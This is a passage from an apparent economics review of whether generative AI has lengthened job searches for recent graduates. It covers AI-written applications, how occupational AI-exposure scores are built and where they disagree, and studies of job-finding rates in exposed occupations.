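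These sources provide little evidence so far about the most recent classes. Students who graduated in May 2026 reached the six-month mark only in November. Fairlie and Wu found no jump in their unemployment over the summer, so it is unlikely that the first few months of job search suddenly became longer. However, data on who is unemployed at one point in time do not show how long each person will take to find a job.

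The closest published figures for early-career workers cover new entrants, job seekers who have never held a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment* reports that in 2025 they had been searching for a median of 10.5 weeks, compared with 9.9 weeks for all unemployed people. The averages were 25.4 and 23.0 weeks. These figures measure searches still in progress, so they overstate how long a new job seeker should expect to search. New entrants are also a poor proxy for graduates, because they include teenagers looking for a first job and exclude any graduate who has had a job before, even a summer one. The gap between new entrants and all unemployed people is small, and one year of figures cannot show whether first-time job seekers are taking longer than they used to.

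### When applications become cheap

Job searches can also take longer when employers want as many workers as before but find it harder to choose among applicants. Generative AI could cause this because job seekers can use it to write a tailored application in seconds. Daniel Chait, who runs the recruiting-software company Greenhouse, told Fortune (2026) that people can buy a tool for about $20 that automatically applies to jobs on Greenhouse's platform. Each job ad there attracts about 254 applicants.

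In *Recruiter Productivity*, Perry (2026) analysed 109 million applications handled by Ashby, another recruiting-software company, between January 2021 and March 2026. Employers received about 100 applications per hire in early 2021 and 291 by early 2026. The share of applications that led to an interview fell from 7–8% to 3.6–4.7%. The engineer in the NPR report got interviews for 4.2% of her applications, which is within that range. If each application has a 1-in-291 chance of leading to an offer, about one in five people who send 450 applications will get no offer.

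These figures do not show that search takes longer. Applications per hire equal the applications each job seeker sends multiplied by the number of job seekers per hire. If everyone sends three times as many applications, applications per hire triple and nobody's chance of finding work changes. The comparison also starts in early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, and part of the increase reflects weaker hiring since then.

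A longer search is more likely if applications also become less informative. A tailored letter used to take time to write, and the applicants most willing to spend that time tended to be the better ones. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post one-off tasks and freelancers bid for them. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal for a coding job matched the posting. Before AI tools spread, a score one standard deviation higher raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job.

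Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market before AI and simulated the loss of written proposals as a signal. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Hires per posted job fell by only 1.5%. If searches had averaged six months before, these changes would make them last about 7.4 months for the most able, 5.3 for the least able, and 6.1 overall. The simulation leaves out AI's other effects, including its effect on how many coders employers want.

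Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured what happened on the same website after April 2023, when the site gave freelancers on certain paid plans a button that wrote proposals for them. Employers could not see who had used it. The study covers 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in two categories. The correlation between a tailored proposal and a callback (a private conversation with the employer) fell by 52%. The correlation between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, rose by 22%. Total hiring did not change detectably in the five months after the launch.

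Together, the two studies suggest that AI-written applications change which people find work much more than how many do. The shift towards track records disadvantages graduates, who have short ones. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) reaches a similar result in theory. As applicants differ more in how well they can polish an application, the best hiring rule moves towards using only qualifications and work history. The paper also proposes a second track, through which some applicants whom that rule would exclude could still be selected based on what they submit.

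Freelance coding differs a good deal from a graduate's first full-time job. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, covers a closer case. In spring 2024 they recruited 137 final-semester students at two Dutch universities to write letters for real entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo, and allowed a random group to use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the firms, who did not know which students had used it, rated that group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher but were no more likely to want an interview. ChatGPT improved the generic parts of the letters but did little for the section on motivation, which mattered most to recruiters. Weaker students gained most, so the letters became more alike. The sample is small, and a one-hour competition during a careers week does not measure the effect of sending more applications.

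*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) measures how much information evaluators lose when writers use ChatGPT. More than 1,100 job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, inside and outside their own field, and more than 800 evaluators judged their expertise, according to Columbia Business School. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9%. The result reversed for writers from countries where English is not the main language. Among these writers, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators could more easily tell them apart.

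Help with writing can also speed up hiring. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) studied nearly half a million people on an online job platform and randomly gave some of them software that corrected their résumés. Those who got it were 8% more likely to find work, and their employers were no less satisfied. The software predated generative AI and could only improve text that the applicant had already written. Part of the gain may have come at the expense of other applicants, and that part would disappear if everyone had the software.

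Employers use AI to write too, and this can waste job seekers' time. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) describes an experiment in June and July 2023 on 181,962 employers who were new to an online labour platform. A random group was offered a tool that used AI to turn a sentence or two into a full job advertisement. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports later results, in which employers offered the tool were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but made no more hires. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that AI-written posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire. Some of the extra posts came from employers who only wanted to see who was available. Job seekers sent 106,565 more applications to employers offered the tool.

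Vacancies should now take longer to fill if AI has seriously damaged matching across the economy, and less time if demand for workers is weak. The evidence is split. In Perry's data, the median time from opening a job to the first hire has been steady since the second quarter of 2023, at about 8 weeks for business roles and 11 for technical ones. An Indeed executive says in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) that jobs take almost 25% longer to fill than before the pandemic. The two companies serve different employers, and their comparisons start from different dates. Time to fill also excludes jobs that employers never fill, and Greenhouse estimates that employers are not actively trying to fill 18–22% of the jobs they post.

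## Assigning AI exposure to people who have never had a job

To find out whether AI has slowed hiring, most researchers compare people in occupations that AI could affect a great deal with people in occupations it could affect less. This requires scoring each occupation's exposure to AI and assigning each person to an occupation. Several sets of exposure scores exist, though they disagree. Assigning the right occupation is harder, especially for a recent graduate who has only worked in a café.

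### Scoring an accountant

The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study led by researchers at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 separately gave the tasks one of three labels:

- E1 if a language model, used through an ordinary chat window, could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality;
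- E2 if the model alone could not do that, but software built on top of it could;
- E0 if neither could.

In the main version of the score, an E1 task counts as 1, an E2 task as 0.5 and an E0 task as 0. Tasks that the database lists as core to the occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones. The table shows the calculation for a simplified accountant with six invented tasks.

| Task | Weight | Label | Weight × value |
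|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report explaining a client's accounts | 2 | E1 | 2 |
| Match the ledger to bank statements | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Prepare tax returns | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Question staff about how they handle cash | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Email clients about missing documents | 1 | E1 | 1 |
| Count stock in a warehouse | 1 | E0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 5 |

The accountant's exposure is 5/10, or 0.50. Counting only the E1 tasks gives a lower bound of 0.30, and counting E2 tasks in full gives an upper bound of 0.70. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) lists scores for real occupations based on GPT-4's labels. Accountants and auditors score 0.560, computer programmers 0.950, and fast food and counter workers (a category that includes baristas) 0.097.

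A high score means that AI could save a lot of time in an occupation, not that employers will need fewer people. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open whether the time saved would help workers or replace them. The labels are also a matter of judgement, and GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 65.6% of them. They agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, but each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. Averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels some of these differences, so the human and GPT-4 scores for whole occupations are fairly close. A few results still look odd. Barbers, for example, come out as fairly exposed because the weights take little account of how much each task matters to the job.

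*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes the scores as a measure of what a language model could feasibly do in early 2023 and notes that researchers who reuse them often leave out the original paper's caveats.

### Usage and patents

Another approach measures what people do with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one such measure, Massenkoff and McCrory's "observed exposure". A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Uses in which Claude does the whole task count in full, and uses in which it assists a person count half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

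Suppose the simplified accountant spends 20% of his time on reports, which people write with Claude's help, and 30% on matching ledgers, which people hand over to Claude entirely. If people use Claude too little for his other tasks to count, his observed exposure is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.40.

For most occupations the gap between the two measures is wider. Eloundou and colleagues' scores imply that language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while Claude usage covers 33%. Some feasible tasks hardly appear in the usage data. Authorising a repeat prescription, for instance, has the highest feasibility rating, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it. The two measures also rank occupations differently. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure and low on current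 use.

Usage data are also biased, because Claude's users are not representative of workers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), by Yin and Ogut, examines how much exposure scores based on such data reflect which occupations a platform reaches. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the choice of platform changed its estimates of AI's effect on employment by 42 to 93%.

The third type of measure is older than ChatGPT. Webb (2020) compared the wording of AI patents with that of job tasks. If a doctor's tasks include diagnosing a condition and many AI patents describe diagnosing disease, the doctor's exposure goes up. The patents mostly describe earlier kinds of machine learning, so the measure may miss AI's ability to draft a letter or write a program, which matters most for many graduate jobs.

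Webb's measure is still useful as a check. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, finds that the Eloundou scores largely capture how much of a job is mental work, while Webb's do not. If Rai is right, anything else that has hurt office jobs since 2022 will look like an effect of AI in a study that relies on the Eloundou scores. Rai suggests controlling for the amount of mental work in each occupation, but also says that nobody has yet shown that Webb's patent-based measure captures AI exposure any better.

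### Changing the rater

Researchers can rerun the Eloundou method with newer models, but the results vary with the model used. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three recent models the same instructions and tasks. The models' average exposure scores ranged from 14% to 51% of an average job's tasks, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University, one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51% as high risk. Accountants ranked high with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and much lower with Google's Gemini 2.5.

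Yin and colleagues then ran the same employment analysis with each set of scores, comparing changes in more and less exposed groups. Estimates for individual workers varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the scoring. Estimates for counties ranged from a statistically significant negative effect to a positive one that was not significant.

Models can give different average scores without much harm to a study that only sorts occupations into more and less exposed groups, but it is a problem if they rank occupations differently. Yin told Northwestern that the models' rankings barely correlated. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports more consistent results from three models that scored tasks on a different scale. Each model scored 43–44% of tasks as zero, and the scores were related to other measures of AI exposure in broadly the same way whichever model produced them. The instructions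 probably explain part of the difference in consistency. To choose between E0 and E2, a model has to guess what software somebody could build, and models may well differ more on that than on simpler questions.

Most studies of hiring avoid the problem by using the original GPT-4 labels. Their results are therefore comparable, but the studies also share any errors in those labels, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. The Economic Innovation Group repeated its analysis with several exposure measures and, according to Brookings, reached broadly the same conclusions each time.

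### The last job and the job sought

Even a perfect exposure score helps only if it is matched to the right person. The CPS records an unemployed person's last occupation, not the one they hope to enter. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Fed article, Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate whom AI prevents from ever becoming a programmer. The survey would not count her as an unemployed programmer. If she had worked as a barista while studying, it would count her as a barista, so her exposure would be 0.097 instead of the programmer's 0.950.

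Unemployed people who have never worked have no past occupation from which to assign AI exposure. In 2024 they made up 647,000 of the 6.76 million unemployed people in the United States, or 9.6%, according to BLS's *Unemployed persons by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*. In BLS's breakdown by age, more than half were teenagers and only 155,000 were aged 20 to 24, or about 44 survey respondents a month.

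Graduates who have worked as baristas distort the estimates more than graduates who have never worked, because their records look complete. Suppose that 1,000 unemployed people last worked in low-exposure jobs and that 300 of them find work in a month, a job-finding rate of 30%. Now add 100 unemployed computer science graduates who last worked in cafés, of whom only 10 find work because employers have stopped hiring junior programmers. The rate for the low-exposure group falls to 310 out of 1,100, or 28.2%, while the rate for former programmers does not change. An economist comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that the job market had got worse for people in low-exposure work.

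### What each remedy assumes

Assigning AI exposure by a person's last occupation assumes that people look for the kind of work they did before. This is reasonable for someone with ten years in one trade, and often for someone who has just lost a first professional job. It is least reasonable for new graduates, most of whom studied so they could leave the work they had been doing.

Atkinson and Yamco count new workers by the occupation of the job they find, instead of using the occupations of unemployed people. Massenkoff and McCrory do something similar for 22- to 25-year-olds, dividing the number who start jobs in exposed occupations by the number of people in the age group. This method assigns the right occupation to people who find a job, but none to graduates who are still searching. The resulting rate of entry into exposed jobs can fall even if no employer has cut hiring, because fewer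 young people may be applying. Anthropic's page mentions that some may have stayed in their existing jobs or gone back to university.

Ahn and Carollo use destinations differently, to estimate the number of vacancies per job seeker in each occupation. The CPS does not show which jobs unemployed people want, so they divide all the unemployed among occupations in proportion to the jobs that unemployed people found over the previous twelve months. This can hide the change they are looking for. Suppose 1,000 people are unemployed, 10 of every 100 jobs found are in programming, and there are 50 programming vacancies. The method assigns 100 job seekers to programming, or 0.50 vacancies each. If programming vacancies and hires both halve while other hiring stays the same, programming accounts for 5 of every 95 jobs found. The method then assigns it only 53 job seekers, so the ratio falls only to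 0.47. If 100 people still want to be programmers, the true ratio is 0.25. Ahn and Carollo report essentially the same results when they use the occupations recorded in the survey, but for new graduates the recorded occupation may be a past job, such as barista, rather than the one they want.

A third option is to assign exposure by field of degree. A researcher could take people who graduated in each subject before ChatGPT, see which occupations they entered, and average those occupations' scores. Suppose half of computer science graduates became software developers (0.873), a fifth took other computing jobs (0.736), a fifth became managers (0.482) and a tenth worked in shops (0.342). The degree would score 0.71. The method assumes that new graduates want the same jobs as earlier ones did. It works well for nursing or accounting but badly for history, because history graduates enter so many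 occupations that their score tends towards the average.

Field of degree has the advantage of being set before a graduate starts looking for work, so the result of her search cannot alter it. However, students who chose their subject after 2022 may have had AI in mind, which would change the mix of graduates in each field. The main obstacle is that the monthly CPS does not record what graduates studied. The American Community Survey, a larger Census Bureau survey, does, but it does not follow the same people from month to month, so it cannot show who moved from unemployment into a job. Anthropic's page lists recent graduates with credentials in exposed fields as a possible next step for research.

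### Ahn and Carollo's four steps

The fourth remedy is imputation, or filling in a missing score from other information. About 10% of the unemployed people in Ahn and Carollo's data have no usable occupation, including some whose last job was in the military. The two economists fill the gaps in four steps, each covering people the earlier steps did not.

1. They use the person's own score from an earlier month. About 9% of unemployed people are still without a score afterwards.
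2. They use the person's average score within the same four-month block of interviews, which leaves about 7%.
3. They use the person's average over both blocks, before and after the eight-month break, which leaves about 5%.
4. They give everyone who remains the average score of people with the same demographic characteristics and education who worked in only one month of the survey.

The second and third steps can use information from the future. If a graduate with no work history is unemployed in January and becomes a programmer in March, her January record gets a programmer's exposure score. Like the destination method, these steps are therefore more likely to score people who found work. About 55% of new entrants still have no occupation after the third step. Most of the others must have got theirs from a job they found later, since new entrants by definition have no earlier one. If a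 researcher stops here and drops everyone without a score, the remaining new entrants are disproportionately people who found work, and their measured job-finding rate is too high.

The fourth step brings the others back but provides little information about what work they want. A computer science graduate and a history graduate of the same age and sex get the same score. Averaging also produces scores that fit nobody. If half the people in a comparison group were programmers and half were counter workers, everyone assigned the group's average would score 0.52, which would place them with secretaries and accountants in Ahn and Carollo's exposure bands.

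Ahn and Carollo ran their analysis with and without the fourth step and concluded that their findings hold either way. People who still have no score after the third step make up about 5% of unemployed people. They account for about 0.2 percentage points of the 0.7-point rise in the unemployment rate between November 2022 and May 2026, or more than a quarter of it.

The exposure groups these people are assigned to affect the size of the result. Without the fourth step, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.4 points in the least exposed. With it, the rise in the least exposed group is 0.9 points. If the figure for the most exposed group stays at 1.4, the difference between the groups falls from 1.0 to 0.5 points. The most exposed workers still fare worst, as Ahn and Carollo say, but about half of the difference depends on how they classify people for whom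 the survey has almost no information about intended work.

### Three people, four methods

The table applies each method to three people: a computer science graduate who has worked as a barista and cannot find a programming job, a junior accountant who has been laid off, and a computer science student who goes straight from university into software development.

| Method | Graduate | Laid-off accountant | Student |
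|---|---|---|---|
| Last occupation | 0.097 | 0.560 | Never counted as unemployed |
| Occupation of job found | None while searching; 0.097 if she goes back to the café | Depends on his next job: 0.560 in accounting, 0.342 in a shop | 0.873 |
| Field of degree | 0.71 | The score for his degree, if he has one | 0.71 |
| Ahn and Carollo's imputation | 0.097 | 0.560 | Outside their main analysis |

Imputation does not change the graduate's exposure score, because it fills only blank records and hers contains a café job. If she had never worked, it would have given her a score, but probably not a programmer's. The accountant is the easiest case because his last occupation is a good guide to the work he wants. Replacing it with the job he eventually finds would make the measure worse. If he gave up on accounting and took a job in a shop, the destination method would count him as a successful hire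 in a low-exposure occupation.

Only the destination method and field of degree give a sensible AI exposure score to a student who goes straight from school into her first job. Ahn and Carollo's main results don't include her because they cover moves between employment and unemployment, and she was never unemployed.

Assigning exposure by last occupation or by imputation tends to understate any effect of AI on graduates, because it classifies some of the people AI may have shut out of exposed jobs as less exposed. Assigning it by the occupation people enter can overstate the effect if young people are avoiding exposed occupations by choice. One study can therefore find no difference in job finding by last occupation while another finds fewer young people entering exposed jobs, and both may have measured correctly.

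## Job finding among the unemployed in exposed occupations

Economists first looked for AI's effect by comparing unemployment rates in more and less exposed occupations, and they found little. Later studies of worker flows show that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work since the end of 2022. Almost all of this evidence covers workers of every age, so it doesn't isolate the effect on early-career workers.

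### Unemployment rates by exposure

*AI and Jobs*, a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, sorted occupations into five equally sized groups by exposure to AI. Its main exposure score uses the judgements of about 2,000 online gig workers on how closely various uses of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. The study also checked whether exposed workers were giving up on work or changing careers instead. The share of the most exposed workers who were outside the labour force a year later had been roughly flat since 2022, and moves into less exposed occupations were rarer than in 2018. Among young workers and recent graduates, unemployment rose slightly in both exposed and less exposed occupations.

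The least exposed group is an awkward benchmark because it includes many manual jobs, where unemployment rises and falls more with the economy. Eckhardt and Goldschlag therefore also compared the most exposed workers with everyone else, using five exposure scores. With the GPT-4 labels of Eloundou and colleagues, the most exposed workers' unemployment rate rose by about 0.2 points more than everyone else's between 2022–23 and 2024–25. With a similar score from an older OpenAI model, the difference was 0.3 points. The other three scores, including Webb's patent measure, showed no clear difference. The comparison also came early, when only about 9% of US businesses were using AI to produce goods or services.

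In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale report no increase in the share of unemployed people coming from exposed occupations during the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They say their approach would detect disruption across the whole economy but could miss disruption limited to a few occupations.

A rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers could be easy to miss. Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group, in which AI could speed up at least 75% of tasks, makes up 4% of the labour force. By a rough calculation, if its unemployment rate rose by 1.4 points and other groups' rates by 0.4 to 0.6, its share of all unemployed people would rise from about 3.0% to 3.8%. A monthly survey that finds about 2,000 unemployed people would include some 16 more from this group. The group's increase would add less than 0.06 points to the total unemployment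 rate. Atkinson and Yamco put the largest possible effect of young workers in exposed occupations on the total rate at 0.1 points.

In the St. Louis Fed's *Is AI Contributing to Rising Unemployment?* (2025), Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan found that unemployment had risen more in occupations more exposed to AI. They compared each occupation's exposure, and its workers' use of AI, with the change in its unemployment rate between 2022 and 2025. Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest exposure (about 80%), the highest adoption (45%) and the largest rise in unemployment (1.2 percentage points), according to Reason (2025). Fortune (2025) reports a correlation of 0.57 between exposure and rising unemployment, so exposure accounts for about a third of the variation between occupations in how much unemployment changed.

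Ozkan and Sullivan wrote that the US "may be witnessing the early stages of AI-driven job displacement" (quoted in CFO Brew, 2025), but they presented the result as a correlation. A single extreme occupation can also raise a correlation. Computing had boomed during the pandemic, and Ozkan later said in the St. Louis Fed's *Six Questions for an Economist on Employment and Generative AI* (2026) that part of its weakness may be a return toward normal.

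### Slower job finding, few extra separations

Ahn and Carollo of the Federal Reserve Board tracked people's moves between employment and unemployment in the CPS. They scored occupations with the GPT-4 labels and divided workers into four groups. The table gives average monthly rates from January 2012 to May 2026, and the rise in each group's unemployment rate after the end of 2022.

| Tasks exposed to AI | Examples | Share of labour force | Job-finding rate | Separation rate into unemployment | Rise in unemployment |
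|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | Cooks, cleaners | 34% | 27.7% | 2.0% | 0.4 points |
| 25–50% | Teachers, nurses | 43% | 27.3% | 0.9% | 0.4 points |
| 50–75% | Accountants, secretaries | 19% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 0.6 points |
| 75% or more | Software developers, bookkeeping clerks | 4% | 24.4% | 0.8% | 1.4 points |

Exposed workers normally have low unemployment because they rarely lose their jobs, although they take longer than others to find new ones. After 2022, their job-finding rate fell persistently and by more than any other group's. Their separation rate also edged up, but the difference from other groups was much smaller. (Including imputed scores raises the 0.4 points for the least exposed group to 0.9.)

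In the steady-state formula, the top group's average separation rate (*s*) of 0.8% and job-finding rate (*f*) of 24.4% imply an unemployment rate of 3.2%. For job finding alone to raise that rate by 1.4 points, *f* would have to fall by nearly a third, to about 16.7%. The actual fall was probably somewhat smaller, since separations also rose a little. In the least exposed group, a 0.4-point rise would require *f* to fall only from 27.7% to about 26.0%.

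Kaymak (2026), in the Cleveland Fed commentary *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, also concludes that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people there are taking longer to find new jobs, not because they are losing jobs faster.

Ahn and Carollo then added a measure of AI adoption, the share of an industry's job advertisements that mention AI or machine-learning skills. They used exposure and adoption to divide workers into four groups. The unemployment rate rose by just under one percentage point among workers with high exposure in high-adoption industries, who make up about 24% of the labour force. It rose by about half a point among those with high exposure in low-adoption industries, such as hospital nurses, and by 0.4 points among those low on both measures. It fell slightly in the small group with low exposure in high-adoption industries.

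Employed people in exposed jobs also became less likely to change employers. Among people working in two successive months, the share who told the CPS they had changed employer fell most in the top exposure group. It was still falling in that group in the second half of 2025, when job switching in the other groups had begun to recover. The CPS also asks people who stay with their employer whether their main activities at work have changed. From about 2025, the share reporting a change rose faster in the top group than in the others, which suggests that employers were rearranging work among existing staff.

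Slower job finding could mean that employers want fewer workers or that job seekers are holding out for better offers. Wage growth helps distinguish the two. Before 2023, wages grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster for workers whose occupations were one standard deviation more exposed than for otherwise similar workers. Afterwards, the advantage was about half as large. Slower hiring together with weaker relative wage growth fits a fall in demand better than job seekers becoming pickier.

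### Vacancies per job seeker

Market tightness is the number of vacancies per unemployed person. Ahn and Carollo took vacancies by industry from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers and divided them among occupations in proportion to online job advertisements. If 30% of the advertisements in banking are for financial analysts, they count 30% of banking vacancies as analyst jobs.

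Exposed occupations still have more vacancies per job seeker than other occupations. But since 2023 that ratio has been below its pre-pandemic level in the exposed groups, especially in high-adoption industries, while it has largely returned to that level for less exposed workers. The vacancy figures are imperfect because employers post some jobs they are not trying to fill, and nobody knows whether this is more common in exposed occupations.

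In the first half of 2026, job-finding and job-switching rates recovered somewhat for exposed workers in high-adoption industries, and the labor market for these workers became tighter. Ahn and Carollo suggest that employers may have become less uncertain about the economy and about what AI can do. An employer unsure whether software will do a junior analyst's work next year has a reason to delay filling the post until the answer is clearer. The improvement covers only a few months, and the monthly figures are averages over a year, so its size is hard to judge.

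### How much it adds to the natural rate

The natural rate of unemployment is the rate that remains after removing the effects of the business cycle. Using two methods, Ahn and Carollo estimate that it has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since the arrival of large language models.

One analysis is statistical. For each of the four exposure and adoption groups, they split the monthly job-finding and separation rates into a slow trend, a cycle and random noise, leaving out March 2020 to December 2021. They used the trends to calculate each group's unemployment rate, *u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*), where *s* is the separation rate and *f* the job-finding rate, and averaged the results by share of the labour force. They then held each group in turn at its December 2022 level to measure its contribution to the rise. Exposed workers in high-adoption industries accounted for 0.12 percentage points,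 exposed workers in low-adoption industries for 0.05, and workers low on both measures for another 0.05.

Ahn and Carollo stress that the margin of error is wide and describe the result as an upside risk to the natural rate. The result also depends on the assumed length of the cycle, which they set at three years. Their data end three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. In such a model, a hiring slump that outlasts the assumed cycle looks like a trend, even if it later ends.

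Their other method starts from mismatch, the idea that unemployment can persist when job seekers and vacancies are in different occupations. Suppose there are 100 unemployed people and 100 vacancies. Sixty of the people but only 40 of the vacancies are in programming, and the rest are in care work. Twenty programmers would have to become carers for the numbers to match, so mismatch accounts for 20 of the 100. If moving were easy, job-finding rates would even out across occupations. A widening spread in people's chances of finding work is therefore a sign of growing mismatch, and Ahn and Carollo derive an approximate formula:

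rise in structural unemployment ≈ *U* / (*α* × *f* × √(2π)) × rise in the spread.

*U* is the unemployment rate (4%), *f* is the job-finding rate (0.3), and *α* measures how strongly hiring responds to vacancies. The spread is the standard deviation of people's estimated chances, and a 0.8 percentage point rise in it is attributed to language models. The formula gives 0.14 points when *α* is 0.3 and 0.09 points when *α* is 0.5.

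The widening spread in estimated job-finding chances is the weak part of this calculation. Ahn and Carollo estimated each person's chance of finding work from age, sex, education, labour market tightness, AI exposure and AI adoption, using 43,778 observations from 2023 onwards. They then applied the same coefficients to every year back to 2012. With fixed coefficients, the estimates can spread out over time only if people's characteristics or scores change, and the adoption scores rose sharply in 2024 and 2025. The widening therefore partly reflects more job advertisements mentioning AI, and it does not directly show that job seekers' actual chances have diverged.

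The regression also has no data from before 2023, so it cannot show a change on its own. In the regression, exposed workers in high-adoption industries were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find work in a given month than workers low on both measures. But the simple gap between the two groups averaged 5.6 points over the whole period from 2012, so most of the difference probably predates 2023.

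### Strongly attached workers

Borovičková and Macaluso, the Richmond Fed economists who traced the rise in long-term unemployment to slower exits from unemployment, then examined whose exits had slowed. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026) divides people by how firmly they are attached to work. Of two people of the same age and education, one may hold the same job for years while the other moves in and out of unemployment. Surveys don't record these latent types, so the paper infers them from people's labour market histories, using a statistical model developed by Ahn, Hobijn and Şahin.

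- Primary workers, about 55% of the population, are almost always employed.
- Secondary workers, about 14%, are strongly attached to the labour market but unemployed more often.
- Tertiary workers, about 31%, are weakly attached and often outside the labour force.

Secondary workers make up most of the unemployed in almost every year, although they are the smallest group. Primary workers seldom become unemployed, and when they do, they have historically found work fastest. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for primary workers and by 2 points for secondary workers.

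Job finding falls most for primary workers in every recession. In the Great Recession after 2008, it fell 19 points for primary workers and 10 for secondary workers. The recent fall is also largest for primary workers, but secondary workers have lost unusually little. The recent fall is measured from a peak to a trough, which exaggerates it somewhat when the figures are noisy, and the sample of unemployed primary workers is small.

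Borovičková and Macaluso also sorted workers into four equal groups by Webb's patent measure. Before 2023 the groups' rates of leaving unemployment moved together over the business cycle. Since then the rates have diverged, falling most in the most exposed group.

### How much of the fall is in exposed occupations

A large fall in a small group's job-finding rate may contribute little to the fall in the overall rate. Suppose secondary workers are 60% of the unemployed and their rate falls by 2 points. That lowers the overall rate by 1.2 points. If primary workers are 10% of the unemployed and their rate falls by 13 points, that lowers the overall rate by 1.3 points, only slightly more.

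*Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) calculates how much five groups of workers contributed to the fall in the unemployment outflow rate from July 2023 to March 2026. This rate counts people who give up the search as well as those who find work. The groups are tertiary workers, plus primary and secondary workers each split at the median of Webb's exposure measure. Less exposed workers accounted for roughly half of the fall, and secondary workers in less exposed occupations made the largest single contribution. Workers in highly exposed occupations accounted for at most about a third. Changes in the mix of the five groups accounted for less than 3%.

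Exposed workers' share of a fall in the overall outflow rate would overstate AI's part if whatever slowed hiring for everyone else also affected them. Suppose exposed workers are a quarter of the unemployed, and their outflow rate falls by 6 points while everyone else's falls by 4. The overall rate then falls by 4.5 points, of which exposed workers contribute 1.5, or a third. But if their rate had also fallen by only 4 points, the overall rate would still have fallen by 4. Only 0.5 of the 4.5 points, or 11%, is specific to exposed workers.

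AI could also have slowed exits from unemployment for less exposed workers, which would make its true share of the slowdown larger. An unemployed programmer who applies for a job in a shop competes with shop workers, but the decomposition would count a shop worker's longer search as part of the general slowdown. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI matters but that forces common to all workers matter more, and warn that retraining programmes for exposed workers would not address most of the fall.

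### Whether AI is the cause

Borovičková and Macaluso attribute the gap between primary and secondary workers to AI because, among primary workers, the decline is concentrated in exposed occupations. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but people in more and less exposed occupations also differ in many other ways.

Webb's measure ranks computer programmers, financial analysts and engineers near the top, and construction and food service workers near the bottom. Ahn and Carollo find a similar pattern with scores built on language models, which is somewhat reassuring because the patents behind Webb's measure mostly concern older forms of machine learning. However, both measures place programmers among the most exposed, so a slump in the technology industry would show up in either.

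Borovičková and Macaluso note one earlier period, the early 2000s, when a similar gap opened between exposed and less exposed primary workers, and they attribute it to the spread of personal computers. But many programmers and engineers also lost their jobs in the dot-com crash just before that gap opened. If the crash caused it, the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring could have caused part of the present gap. The earlier gap was brief, however, while the current one has been widening since 2023.

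Among the unemployed in Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group, the share with a college degree rose by 23 percentage points between 2012–19 and 2023–26, and the share who were women fell by 13 points. The group includes software and web developers, but also billing clerks, data entry keyers and file clerks, whose exposure scores are just as high. The unemployed in it now look more like developers and less like clerks. This could be because clerical jobs have been disappearing for decades, but it also suggests that something has hurt graduate technical work in particular. Graduates tend to search for longer, so the change in who is unemployed may have lowered the group's job-finding rate by itself.

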